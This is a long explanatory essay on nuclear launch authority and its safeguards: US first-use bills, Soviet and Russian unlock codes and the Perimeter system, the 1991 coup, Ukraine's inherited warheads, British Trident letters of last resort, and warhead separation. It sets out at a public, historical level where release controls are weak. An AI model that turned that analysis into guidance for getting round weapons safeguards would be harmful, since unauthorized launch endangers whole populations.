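The main bill in Congress to limit the president's authority, the U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), would forbid spending federal money on a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have introduced versions of it since the Obama administration, including in January 2025.

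Under the bill's unusual definition, a strike counts as first use unless the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or its allies. This would give the two officials a formal role that they do not have today. Read literally, the definition might also count a launch on warning as first use, because the enemy missiles would still be in the air.

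In practice, the bill would make it easier for officers at the command centre to decide whether an order is legal, because anyone can find out whether Congress has declared war, while deciding whether a strike is proportionate takes judgement. The bill's findings are less helpful to the officers because they state that officers "must carry out" a presidential nuclear order under military law, without mentioning the duty to refuse an illegal one.

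Critics doubt that a law can draw such a clear line. Presidents regularly fight without a declaration of war, and limiting how a commander-in-chief fights a war already under way could raise serious constitutional problems. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, told the Senate in 2017 that "hard cases make bad law". Blair thought the bill was a good step but worried that a president would eventually make an ill-conceived nuclear decision in a conflict that lasts for years. The 2025 text partly addresses this concern by requiring express authorization for a nuclear strike, but a broad authorization would still leave the timing and the targets to the president.

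A no-first-use law would go further and ban a first strike even if Congress consented. The Common Dreams opinion article *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button* suggests wording that binds the armed forces as well as the president, so that no service member could lawfully carry out such an order. Betts and Waxman reply that American and NATO strategy has always kept the option of first use and there is no consensus for giving it up.

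Perry and Tom Collina, an arms-control specialist, want to give the president more time to decide by taking land-based missiles off alert and ending the option to launch on warning. Weaver objects that the Minuteman's guidance system was built to run continuously and often fails when crews switch it back on. He also fears that two countries with missiles off alert would race to put them back on alert in a crisis, and that whichever finished first might be tempted to strike. Perry and Collina's proposals would reduce the risk of a false alarm starting a war, but a president set on striking first could still use submarines.

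### Bills and policy in 2025 and 2026

None of these proposals had become law by late 2026. In May 2025 Representative Scott Peters introduced a bill resembling half of the Betts–Waxman plan. It would have the secretary of defense certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal. Markey also drafted his limit as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A year later, the House version of the Markey–Lieu bill had gone no further than referral to two committees, according to the tracking page *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (wtfvote.us, 2025). In a 2023 Chicago Council on Global Affairs poll, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority.

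The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, made the question more urgent. On 7 April Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight", and in June he spoke of an "ultimate alternative". He said on 15 October that he would not use nuclear weapons against Iran. Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* reported that more than 200 civil society groups still asked Congress to intervene, because they gave that one statement little weight after his repeated threats.

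The same war showed that a vote in Congress may achieve little. In June both chambers adopted a resolution directing the president to end the hostilities. It needed no presidential signature, but the White House disputed its validity. Trump ignored it, according to Murray in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran*. A similar measure failed in the Senate in November, 48 to 51. Senator Tim Kaine, who led the effort, admitted that Congress "can't make a president follow the law" and said Democrats were considering the war's funding as another route.

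Funding restrictions work slowly, and a nuclear strike could be over in an hour. A first-use statute would have to work by giving the few officers who take the president's call a clear legal ground for refusing. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but the 2025 bills lapse with the old Congress, and a new bill would need either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Knight-Boyle thinks it unlikely that any president would limit his own authority. Meanwhile, Klippenstein (2026), in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, quotes Under Secretary Elbridge Colby as saying that the Pentagon is "increasing" the nuclear options available to the president.

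## Soviet and Russian unlock codes

The Soviet Union kept the codes needed to launch its strategic missiles at the top of the military command. Crews had custody of armed missiles, but in peacetime their equipment would not carry out a launch order. In the United States, by contrast, Minuteman crews could launch without an outside code until 1977, and submarine crews until about 1997.

Most of what outsiders know about the Soviet system comes from three people. Valery Yarynich, a retired officer who had helped develop it, began describing it to Bruce Blair in the early 1990s, when Russians still avoided the subject. Blair's research organization published Yarynich's book in 2003, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). Pavel Podvig, who runs an independent research project on Russian nuclear forces, draws on both men. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in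 a book Podvig edited in 2001, states in a note that there is "almost no information" about the Russian command system. When the three agree, they may all be relying on Yarynich.

### Why Moscow kept the codes

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) traces central control back to the first Soviet bombs, which specialists had to assemble from stored components. For years, missile units could not fire a warhead quickly because warheads were stored separately. In the second half of the 1960s, the Soviet Union began keeping missiles ready in silos with their warheads attached, and the crews took custody of the warheads.

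At first, orders travelled over ordinary military communications. Units compared an order's authorization code with one they had received in advance from the General Staff, the central command staff of the armed forces. The codes authenticated orders but did not lock the weapons.

A dispute between rival missile designers, known as the "small civil war", then led the government to study how it would fight a nuclear war. A high-level commission recommended absorbing an attack before retaliating, so launch orders had to get through after nuclear explosions. The engineers who designed the new command system also considered how many people should take part in the decision to launch. They wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. This standard was more ambitious than the published American limits, which cover only accidents. But Podvig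 learned of it from a single interview, and it is hard to see how anyone could have tested a general's loyalty that precisely.

### From alarm to launch

The Soviet leader's nuclear briefcase, the Cheget, is a communications terminal, whereas the American president's card only helps to identify him. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) describes two networks behind it. Kavkaz connects senior officials while they decide what to do, and Kazbek links everyone involved in commanding the strategic forces. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff also have terminals. A retired colonel cited by Russian Defense Policy dates the Cheget to 1983 and says it had to be simple enough for elderly men to use under extreme stress.

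Podvig reconstructs the Soviet procedure roughly as follows:

1. The early-warning system reports an attack to the General Staff, whose duty officer sets up a conference between the leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
2. If they agree, they use their terminals to send a preliminary command. This connects the channels that can carry a launch order, but it launches nothing.
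3. The General Staff waits for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
4. The leader decides whether to order a launch.
5. The General Staff sends the order to the forces with a code that proves it is genuine, a code for the chosen plan and the unlock codes.

The preliminary command is only a permission signal, so leaders could respond to an alarm without committing themselves to war. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported several American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. If Podvig's reconstruction is right, the General Staff would have waited for explosions even if Petrov had believed the alarm and the leaders had sent the preliminary command.

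The Soviet Union could wait because only a small part of its force had to survive. One document Podvig cites assumed that an attack would leave about 15% of the mobile missile launchers, and that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States.

Accounts conflict on how long the leaders would have waited to launch. According to the 2001 chapter, the main Soviet option was launch on warning, which means launching before any enemy warhead lands. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* says the whole system was built on this option. Podvig now argues that Soviet radars detected missiles too late for leaders to rely on warning alone.

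The 2001 chapter also describes a safeguard with no American equivalent. The leader could issue a launch order and release the codes only after the early-warning system had produced a "missile attack" signal. In a first strike there would be no attack to detect, so the leader and the defence minister would have to order the command post to generate the signal by hand. The Betts–Waxman proposal would likewise require other officials to take part in a first strike but not in retaliation, but the Soviet minister had no duty to check whether the strike was lawful.

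### Who could launch without whom

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the General Staff has direct access to the unlock and launch codes and can start an attack "with or without the permission of political authorities". If so, the Cheget authorizes the military to act but does not physically prevent it from acting alone. The American president's card has the same limitation.

The General Staff can send the codes to crews, who then carry out the launch. It can also bypass the crews. Blair reported in 1993 that a signal from higher command could automatically fire many missiles in silos and on mobile launchers. An officer like Harold Hering, who wanted to know whether the president was sane, would then receive no launch order to refuse.

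Central codes and crew-held capability protect against different dangers:

| Danger | Codes held at the centre | Crews hold everything needed |
|---|---|---|
| A crew wants to launch without an order | It lacks the codes | Only other people or crews can stop it |
| An intruder captures a launch site | He has missiles but no codes | He may be able to launch if he can use the crew's equipment |
| An attack destroys the centre | Nobody can launch unless a reserve centre survives | Surviving crews can still launch |
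| Officers at the centre act without permission | They may be able to launch much of the force | They need crews to accept a false order |

Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 crews can each launch alone, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of doing so without an order. The chance that at least one does is about 0.3% a year. Moving the codes to a single centre removes most of that risk, but an attack with a 30% chance of destroying the centre would then have the same chance of leaving nobody able to retaliate.

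Two reserve centres with the same independent odds of destruction would reduce that chance to 2.7%. But three groups of officers would then hold the codes, and any group might misuse them.

### Perimeter, or the "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union built Perimeter in case it lost its central command, and the system entered service in January 1985. It uses rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of nuclear warheads. According to the 2001 chapter, they would fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order and unlock codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could respond without their crews, even if every other link had failed.

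A reserve command post could use its own codes to order a launch under three conditions:

- the leader has given permission in advance, probably together with the preliminary command
- the equipment confirms that contact with the leadership has been lost
- sensors detect nuclear explosions on the country's territory

Podvig adds that the post must also have lost contact with the General Staff's central command post. Perimeter is a form of pre-delegation, but its instruments check conditions that Eisenhower left to his commanders' judgement. Its sensors make it harder for an officer to invent an attack, but a nuclear accident that also cut communications might meet both technical conditions, leaving the people on duty as the last safeguard.

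How much freedom those people have is unknown. Yarynich said that Perimeter would transfer launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, and another account puts three officers there. The version usually called the Dead Hand would launch the rockets without any of them. Designers planned an automatic mode that, once switched on, would launch unless someone told it to stop within a set time. The 2001 chapter says that by all indications Perimeter never entered service in this form, partly because people might have been unable to stop it.

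In the early 1990s, former Soviet officials gave American interviewers conflicting accounts of an automatic launch system. Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said the country had a system that would launch every missile automatically after someone activated it in a crisis. Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a missile research institute, said designers had developed such a system but the head of the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Vitaly Katayev, a defence official in the Communist Party, said the system was operational but not completely automatic.

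Podvig cites Soviet documents that probably deserve more weight than these memories. They describe a proposal to switch on the automatic mode in a crisis and tell the enemy about it, but the leadership did not support the proposal and the system never operated that way. The documents don't rule out a later change.

Yarynich thought Perimeter could make a mistaken war less likely. A leader who received an uncertain alarm could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation remained possible if he was killed. This is a good argument for having a backup system, though it depends on the leader trusting the equipment and the officers in the bunker. It does little to justify keeping the system secret, because an enemy who does not know about Perimeter may still expect to win by killing the leadership.

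### August 1991

On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials and officers isolated President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday residence in Foros, Crimea, and tried to take power. Prosecutors later questioned the officers responsible for his Cheget, and Tsypkin translated their testimony.

Three officers were on duty in a guesthouse about 100 metres from Gorbachev. At 16:32 they lost all communications except a radio telephone to a nearby exchange. They were told from the exchange that there had been "a breakdown". General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told their commander that the lines were supposed to be off and would stay off for 24 hours. Their superior in Moscow heard that a rock slide had damaged the cable. The General Staff recalled the team the next day, and it flew to Moscow on the president's plane with the Cheget, whose memory had been erased.

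Gorbachev could no longer authorize a launch, but it is harder to say who could:

- **Vice-President Gennady Yanaev**, whom the plotters had declared acting president, might have claimed a spare terminal as Gorbachev's successor. Tsypkin found no evidence that he received one, and he had no access to Kazbek.
- **Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov** supported the coup and had his own terminal. Operators in Moscow reportedly deactivated it after Gorbachev's disappeared.
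- **Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the General Staff**, reportedly lost the use of his terminal too. Tsypkin counts him among the plotters' supporters, but a correction in the Los Angeles Times (1991) said that nobody had established this.
- **The General Staff as an organization** still had the codes.

Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who was responsible for the president's terminal, testified that losing it disabled the whole command system. But Yuri Maslyukov, head of the commission that supervised the defence industry, said that the General Staff could still launch a retaliatory strike without the president. Both could be right if Boldyrev meant the normal authorization route and Maslyukov meant the reserve procedures. Valentin Stepankov, one of the prosecutors, concluded that the "supreme generals of the army and the KGB" had held control, according to The Moscow Times. The General Staff could therefore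 probably have launched a strike, while neither Gorbachev nor Yanaev could have launched one through his own terminal.

The design had prevented a crew or a single faction from controlling the arsenal, but the plotters removed the president from the system without breaking a code. The KGB, the security service, ran his communications and switched them off. The officers in Moscow then had to decide whether Yanaev was the legitimate president, which they could not determine from an authentication code. They seem to have avoided the decision by giving nobody a working terminal.

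That restraint depended partly on the commanders of the missile forces, navy and air force doubting that the coup would succeed. They reportedly agreed to block nuclear orders from the plotters. US Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about control of the weapons on 2 September and was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

Russian President Boris Yeltsin later broke up the KGB. By 2004, a protection service that answered only to the president handled his communications, which made it harder for the main security service to cut them off.

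### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union collapsed at the end of 1991, Ukraine had more than 4,500 nuclear weapons on its soil, the third-largest arsenal in the world. The short-range weapons had gone to Russia by May 1992. That left 176 intercontinental missiles, several dozen strategic bombers and 1,650 to 1,900 warheads, depending on the count.

According to a reporter's account on the National Security Archive's website, Ukrainian officers could have fired the shorter-range missiles in their custody, but Moscow kept control of the intercontinental ones. In mid-1993 many of the missile units in Ukraine, including some with custody of warheads, took Ukrainian military oaths, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. The oaths changed whose orders the guards and crews were supposed to obey, but not who could unlock the missiles.

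The Cato Institute quotes an official American history saying that the "preplanned launch codes" remained in underground command centres in Ukraine, while the authority to launch remained in Moscow. The crews probably had some of the information needed for a launch but lacked the release codes that would make it usable.

Custody still made Ukraine important in negotiations, because the warheads could not leave without its cooperation. But like NATO's host countries, Ukraine also risked retaliation if another country launched missiles from its territory. Ukrainian troops could have tried to disable the missiles, but refusing to turn a key might not have prevented a launch if Moscow could fire them remotely.

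Estimates of how long Ukraine needed to gain full control vary:

| Who made the estimate | Time needed | What Ukraine would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Russian officers, cited by Time magazine | 6 to 12 months | The ability to decipher the electronic codes |
| Western analysts, cited in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s nukeless fate* (2023) | 12 to 18 months | Complete operational control |

The Russian officers said Ukraine was already trying to break the codes, especially those for its 500 air-launched cruise missiles and nuclear bombs. They had a reason to exaggerate, since alarm in the West would increase the pressure on Ukraine to disarm. Nobody publicly showed that the codes could be broken in that time, but the Belfer Center also thought Ukraine could develop the missing parts of a nuclear programme fairly quickly.

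An arsenal also needs maintenance. Ukraine had designed and built missiles but not nuclear warheads. Mariana Budjeryn, a historian of Ukraine's disarmament, explains in *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (Arms Control Today) that only Russia had inherited everything needed to make nuclear weapons, including warhead factories. Ukraine would have had to build what it lacked during an economic crisis, while many of its missiles neared the end of their service lives. It had also stopped Russian engineers from doing routine maintenance on them.

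Ukraine could probably have gained control of at least some weapons if it had been willing to pay for the effort and face the reaction. It had about three years, longer than either estimate, before it gave up its claim in 1994 in return for security assurances. The codes alone therefore do not explain why Ukraine never became a nuclear power. They prevented it from having a usable strategic arsenal at independence, which gave Russia and the United States time to negotiate. American and Russian pressure also mattered, and Euromaidan Press mentions threats of international isolation and of cuts in oil and gas supplies.

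### Russian practice since the Soviet collapse

Russia inherited the command system along with the weapons. In 1992, Time reported that Yeltsin's device worked only together with the defence minister's, and that a third device could replace either one. Yeltsin said he had used his briefcase in January 1995, when Russian officers briefly thought a research rocket launched from Norway might be a threat.

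Public accounts disagree about whether the Russian president can authorize a nuclear launch alone. Russian Life (2025) reported that the president gives the primary authorization, but that the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff must both confirm it from their terminals. The Federation of American Scientists' *What do Putin's constitutional changes mean for Russian nuclear launch authority?* cites the Russian military doctrine, which gives the decision to the president. These accounts are compatible if the president has the legal authority to decide but the equipment requires all three officials to act. Podvig finds it almost certain that the Soviet leader lacked sole authority, but he has no reliable information about exactly who had to take part.

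The General Staff's command work moved in December 2014 to a new national centre with a separate section for the nuclear forces, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*. Since 2020, official policy has allowed nuclear use after reliable data on a ballistic missile attack, and in 2024 Russia widened this to include a massive launch of aircraft and other air or space weapons. Podvig thinks Russia may have written these conditions partly to keep an attacker guessing. He suspects that the basic procedure has not changed, since the reasons for waiting until warheads land are still the same.

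Perimeter apparently remains in service, and the commander of the missile forces said in 2011 that it was operational. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the "Dead Hand" in an online exchange with Donald Trump. Trump responded on 1 August by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. Neither man said whether officers in a bunker would still have to approve a launch.

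## British Trident and the letters of last resort

A British submarine crew on patrol can launch its nuclear missiles without an unlock code from outside the submarine. Only procedures and the crew's loyalty prevent a launch that the prime minister has not ordered. If an attack destroys the British government, the captain may have to act on a handwritten letter that a prime minister sealed long before the attack.

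Britain's only nuclear weapons are its Trident missiles, carried by four Vanguard-class submarines, at least one of which is always at sea. The fullest public account of how a launch order would reach that submarine is *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019). John Gower, a retired rear admiral who was responsible for nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, used only facts that were already public.

### From the prime minister to the missiles

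Only the prime minister can order a launch, but in a crisis he or she may name deputies who take over the decision if the prime minister dies. According to Gower, the armed forces have no formal role in the decision and advise only on whether an option is feasible. The order then travels as follows:

1. Officials draft a firing message that identifies the chosen targets and gives the launch time and any restrictions.
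2. The prime minister authenticates the message at one of several secure sites. The main one is a bunker under the Ministry of Defence in London.
3. From then on, two operators handle the message together at every stage.
4. The message goes out by several routes, at least one of which should survive a devastating nuclear attack on Britain.
5. On the submarine, two officers other than the captain authenticate and decode the message. They use two separate sets of cryptographic material, which match the two sets that officers used in the prime minister's presence.
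6. The submarine moves to a safe launch position and fires at the ordered time.

The captain also has a key. In a reply published with Gower's article, Robert Forsyth, a former second-in-command and captain on Britain's earlier Polaris missile submarines, mentions turning it to authorize a launch. WebJosh's *Keir Starmer on Putin, Trump and Europe's Challenge*, apparently a reposted newspaper report from March 2025, describes a drill on HMS Vanguard at which Starmer, then prime minister, saw where the crew stores the launch key. All the keys are on board, whereas American Trident crews have needed a code from outside the submarine since about 1997.

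Nobody can recall a Trident missile after launch, and cancelling an order before launch is unreliable because the submarine keeps radio silence and London can't tell whether a second message has arrived. Officials would therefore advise a prime minister who had doubts to delay the order until the last safe moment. There would usually be time to do so, since the missiles have not been targeted since 1994 and are normally at several days' notice to fire.

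### The argument over locks

In November 2007 the BBC programme *Newsnight* reported that British submarine commanders could launch without a code from the prime minister's office. The Ministry of Defence replied that locks like the American ones were "not relevant", according to Space Daily's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007). The ministry said that a launch required key members of a crew of 150 to work together, and that the command structure on board would first have to be satisfied that the prime minister had given the order.

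That is a real safeguard, but a weaker one than the figure of 150 suggests, because most of the crew never see the message. A sailor who keeps the submarine at launch depth does the same work for a real order, a forged one or a drill, and crews regularly practise the whole sequence up to a simulated launch. The safeguard depends on how many people could recognize a false order. By Gower's description, they include at least the captain and the two officers who authenticate the message, and probably the radio operators.

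The BBC also cited archive papers from the 1960s in which the Navy objected to locks because it thought it wrong to suggest that its officers might defy clear orders. This argument relies on honour and leaves open what would happen if the trust proved misplaced. Kennedy's 1962 order had covered American forces too, which made it harder to treat a lock as an accusation.

Gower's stronger reason is that Britain wants its submarine to be able to retaliate after London has been destroyed. A lock that needed a code from London would then prevent the crew from launching. Speed matters little here, because a crew with several days' notice has plenty of time to enter a code.

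Britain could in principle use a lock that opens by itself after a long silence. A hold-off timer restrains American launch aircraft in a similar way, but its reset signal goes to missiles in silos, which the aircraft crew cannot reach. A submarine's crew controls the submarine's antennas, so mutineers could create the silence and wait for the lock to open. The timer would still delay them, which might give loyal crew members time to act.

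The Royal Air Force's bombs also had no coded locks, which the need to retaliate after the loss of London does not explain. WSWS (2007), a socialist news site, and *British nukes were protected by bike locks* (Smith, 2007) both relay the BBC's finding that until 1998 crews armed these bombs with a simple key like the one for a bicycle lock. By 1977 Britain had 270 of the last type, the WE177, according to *A History of the United Kingdom's WE 177 Nuclear Weapons Programme* (Walker, 2019). Britain deployed it at home, at sea, in Cyprus and in Germany. Aircraft bombs on foreign bases were the kind of weapon that had alarmed the American inspectors in 1960.

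One anonymous contributor to *WE177*, a thread on a pilots' forum, defends the arrangement. He writes that nobody could be alone near a WE177, that staff formally handed over custody at each step from the store to the aircrew, and that the bomb needed no dual key because it belonged entirely to Britain. The last point explains which government controlled the bomb, but a thief who got past the guards would still have needed only a simple key.

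### Writing the letters

A new British prime minister writes the same letter by hand to each of the four submarine captains. These "letters of last resort" contain orders to follow if an attack has killed the prime minister and the deputies. Andy Burnham had to write them in July 2026, as the country's sixth prime minister in ten years.

According to Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026), an Italian news article, the head of the armed forces and other officers bring the prime minister draft letters, which the prime minister may use or ignore, and a shredder for the discarded drafts. Gower, however, says that Cabinet Office staff give the briefing. David Cameron asked an earlier prime minister, John Major, how he had approached the letter. Cameron later had himself lowered from a helicopter onto a submarine to see the safe that held his own letter.

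Il Post lists four options that scholars believe prime ministers have:

- retaliate at once
- do not retaliate
- contact an allied military command, such as the American or Canadian one, and follow its instructions
- let the submarine's captain decide

*Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (Pashby, 2026) quotes a slightly different list that the *Guardian* published in 2016. As quoted there, the list includes "Go to Australia" and has no option to hold fire. The UK Defence Journal traces the reported options to *The Human Button*, a 2008 BBC radio documentary, so the lists may have a common origin. No evidence shows that any prime minister has chosen from these lists.

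The last two options in Il Post's list pass the decision to someone else. A captain told to use his own judgement would have as much power over the missiles as the prime minister had. If the letter put him under American command, his officers would need a way to authenticate American orders, and nobody has publicly explained how they would do so.

The letters lie in a safe inside another safe on each submarine. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened. Pashby asked the Ministry of Defence in July 2026 for any documents on the options or on plans to release old letters. The ministry replied that it had none and that the Cabinet Office administers the letters. The Cabinet Office had said in 2015 that it did not hold earlier prime ministers' letters.

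### How a captain would know

The captain must decide whether the government still exists before he may open the letter. Gower says only that this takes a considerable time and involves many steps. The best-known check is listening for BBC Radio 4. New Atlas' *The long goodbye* (2026) reports as fact that a captain could open the letter if the BBC and the normal military channels had been silent for more than 48 hours, but Hackaday's *Requiem For Long Wave, As The BBC Goes Silent* (2026) calls the Radio 4 story "probably-apocryphal".

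The BBC ended Radio 4's long-wave broadcasts on 27 June 2026, partly because nobody makes the transmitter's valves any more. According to Il Post, which gives no source, the submarines' new procedures leave out the radio check and rely on other systems, including satellite signals. The switch-off shows the weakness of any single check, since a station can go off the air because of a worn-out valve as well as an attack.

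Some arithmetic shows why the number and variety of checks matter. Let *P* be the chance, before the crew listens, that an attack has destroyed the government. Let *f* be the chance that all the channels would be silent for some harmless reason. If an attack would certainly silence them all, then:

Chance that an attack explains the silence = *P* / (*P* + (1 − *P*) × *f*)

Suppose, with invented figures, that *P* is 1 in 100,000 in a quiet month and that each channel has a 1 in 100 chance of being silent for a harmless reason.

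| What the crew finds | Harmless silence (*f*) | Chance that an attack explains it |
|---|---|---|
| One silent channel | 1 in 100 | 0.1% |
| Three silent channels that fail independently | 1 in a million | 91% |
| Three silent channels, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a shared fault | about 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| The same shared fault, but in a crisis where *P* is 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10,000 | 99% |

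A damaged antenna on the submarine could be such a shared fault, and adding channels helps little if they all depend on it. What the crew knew before the silence matters even more. In a worsening crisis, the government would probably have raised the submarine's readiness and sent it targets, so a captain should be much more suspicious of a silence that follows months of calm.

### An order that nobody can update

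The letter is an order that the prime minister authenticates in advance. Codes authenticate an ordinary firing message, but the letter's authentication depends on custody. The captain trusts it because officials brought it from the prime minister and it has stayed sealed in the safe. The letter takes effect only when nobody with authority is sending orders, so it is a form of pre-delegation, like the permissions Eisenhower gave American commanders, except that the captain does not know its terms until he opens it.

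A living prime minister can replace the letter, but a new letter cannot reach a submerged submarine. A crew on patrol when the government changes therefore presumably keeps the previous prime minister's letter for some weeks. If Britain were attacked during that time, the captain might follow the instructions of a leader voters had just removed.

Nobody can correct the letter after the prime minister and the deputies die. The prime minister had to write it within days of taking office, without knowing who would attack or why. The captain may not know who attacked either, and an order to retaliate is of little use without a target. Surviving officials might have agreed a ceasefire but have no authenticated way to tell him. The Soviet Perimeter system also depended on lost contact, but its sensors had to detect nuclear explosions as well, whereas a British captain has to judge the evidence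 himself.

Because the letter is secret, it helps deter an attack even if it orders the captain to do nothing. As Gower points out, an enemy can never rule out that the prime minister has ordered retaliation. Prime ministers can therefore write the orders they think right if deterrence fails, without weakening deterrence beforehand. Destroying old letters unread protects this freedom, because an enemy who could read the last ten might guess the next one. It also prevents lawyers, ministers and historians from ever reviewing what any prime minister ordered.

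Thin Pinstriped Line's *The bomber will always get through* (2024), a post on a British defence blog, argues that the letters matter far less than their reputation suggests. That is probably right in the sense that they are unlikely to be needed, since an attack would have to kill the prime minister and every deputy, or cut all the communication routes, and still miss the submarine. But Gower also gives the letters as the reason for having no lock, and the lack of a lock affects every patrol.

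### What rests on the crew

Because the submarine has no lock, an enemy cannot disarm it by destroying or corrupting stored codes. Killing the prime minister would also gain the enemy little. Wellerstein suggests that a system needing several people's approval could fall back on a single authority in defined circumstances, which would give an enemy less reason to kill one of the approvers. Britain's arrangement goes further, because it can fall back on a submarine captain.

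The drawback is that a group of officers who wanted to launch without an order would face no barrier controlled from outside the submarine, which carries at most 48 warheads, according to Il Post. Outsiders are much less likely to seize a submarine than an airfield, so a lock would mainly protect against insiders. Britain relies instead on choosing and training those insiders well.

The crew could also refuse a valid order. Forsyth writes that he and the officer he served with agreed not to fire unless they had positive indications that Britain was under attack, because they did not want to start a nuclear war. In Gower's view, this was insubordination and left "a gaping hole" in British and NATO security. If Forsyth's account is accurate, two officers had added a condition to the prime minister's orders without the government's knowledge. A coded lock would not have prevented this, because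 it can't make anyone carry out a launch.

Forsyth also disputes Gower's claim that the military has no role in the decision. British policy allows first use, and Forsyth argues that obeying orders does not relieve a captain of responsibility under international law. The captain would have to judge whether a strike was proportionate, but he may not know what the targets are and cannot ask. He is no better placed than an American launch crew to judge whether an order is lawful. The military's law manual states that commanders must cancel a disproportionate attack, but also that these rules do not regulate nuclear weapons, an exemption Forsyth finds very contentious.

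### What official statements confirm

The rule that only the prime minister may order nuclear use has been stable. Tony Blair stated it in an answer to Parliament (Hansard, 2003). The defence minister Luke Pollard repeated it after Britain and France agreed in July 2025 to coordinate their nuclear forces more closely, according to UK Defence Journal's *Only PM controls UK nuclear weapons says minister*. The UK government's booklet *The UK's nuclear deterrent* (2026) states the same rule and calls the force "fully operationally independent". Case (2026), in *Britain's £50bn nuclear reckoning*, agrees that Britain alone controls the use of its weapons but points out that the country depends on the United States for equipment and know-how.

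These statements establish who has the right to order a launch, but not whether a crew could physically launch without an order. The most detailed public confirmation that a crew could do so is still Gower's from 2019. Britain plans to replace the Vanguard submarines with the Dreadnought class in the 2030s and is developing a new warhead. The government's booklet describes both projects but does not mention locks.

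## Keeping warheads apart from missiles

Some states have stored nuclear warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them, often in the custody of a different organization. Nobody can use such a weapon until someone brings its parts together. A British Trident crew, by contrast, goes to sea with everything it needs for a launch.

Physical separation is a form of authorization because the people who guard the warheads have to agree to release them. A missile commander who wants to launch without an order needs their cooperation as well as his own unit's. Separation also slows him down. The right code can open a lock within seconds, but a warhead in a distant tunnel has to travel by road or rail, and technicians then have to fit it to the missile.

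Convoys and cranes also attract attention. Suppose, with invented figures, that loyal officers have a 10% chance of noticing an unauthorized assembly in any given hour. If the work takes *t* hours, the chance that nobody notices is 0.9<sup>t</sup>, which is 98% for a ten-minute job, 28% for twelve hours and less than 1% for two days.

### When American civilians held the bomb

The first American bombs were easier for Truman to keep from the armed forces because their nuclear core was a separate piece. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission could keep the cores while the Air Force held the rest of the weapon. A Nagasaki-type bomb also took a trained team about two days to assemble, so nobody could have used one on impulse.

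The arrangement weakened as sudden war seemed more likely. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, American commanders could argue more strongly that a handover between two agencies would waste hours they might not have. In April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman transferred nine cores to the Air Force. Eisenhower transferred far more weapons, and by the end of the 1950s the armed forces held most of the stockpile.

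Meanwhile, engineers were eliminating the separate core that civilians could hold back. From about 1957, they built the core permanently into new "sealed-pit" weapons, which made the weapons easier to maintain and quicker to use. Civilian custody had long stopped being much of a barrier by the time the last finished weapons passed to the military in 1967.

For about five years before Kennedy's 1962 order, American forces had some weapons with neither a removable core nor a coded lock. The alert aircraft that alarmed Holifield's committee in 1960 date from that period. The Soviet Union stopped storing warheads apart from its silo missiles later in the 1960s.

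### India and Pakistan

India's declared policy is not to use nuclear weapons first, which reduces its need for weapons that can be fired immediately. By most accounts, its Department of Atomic Energy holds the nuclear cores, a defence research agency holds the other warhead parts, and the armed forces hold the missiles and aircraft. A general would therefore need both agencies to cooperate to obtain a usable weapon.

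The Indian government has not published the details. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) write only that separate storage in India has "long been assumed". They estimate that India had about 190 warheads and Pakistan about 170 in January 2026. The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026) reports that more than 160 of the Indian warheads are for launchers already in operation.

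Pakistan has not promised not to use nuclear weapons first, because it wants them to offset India's larger conventional forces. Its officials have said that it stores warheads apart from their delivery vehicles and protects them with code locks. They had reason to stress these controls after September 2001, when the United States feared that extremists might obtain a Pakistani weapon. No outsider has publicly verified either claim.

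Separate storage can also provide very different degrees of protection. Keeping warheads and missiles in two buildings on the same base might stop a lone thief but would barely delay a missile unit acting together. Separation would be especially hard to maintain for the short-range Nasr missile, which Pakistan designed for use against an invading army. Commanders would want the warheads near the front before the invaders cut the roads.

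### China's central store

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) give the best public description of Chinese practice in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, part of the regular Nuclear Notebook survey of the world's arsenals. They estimate that China has about 620 warheads and keeps nearly all of them in storage. The main store is in the Qinling mountains of central China, and each missile base has a smaller regional one. The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces, controls the warheads.

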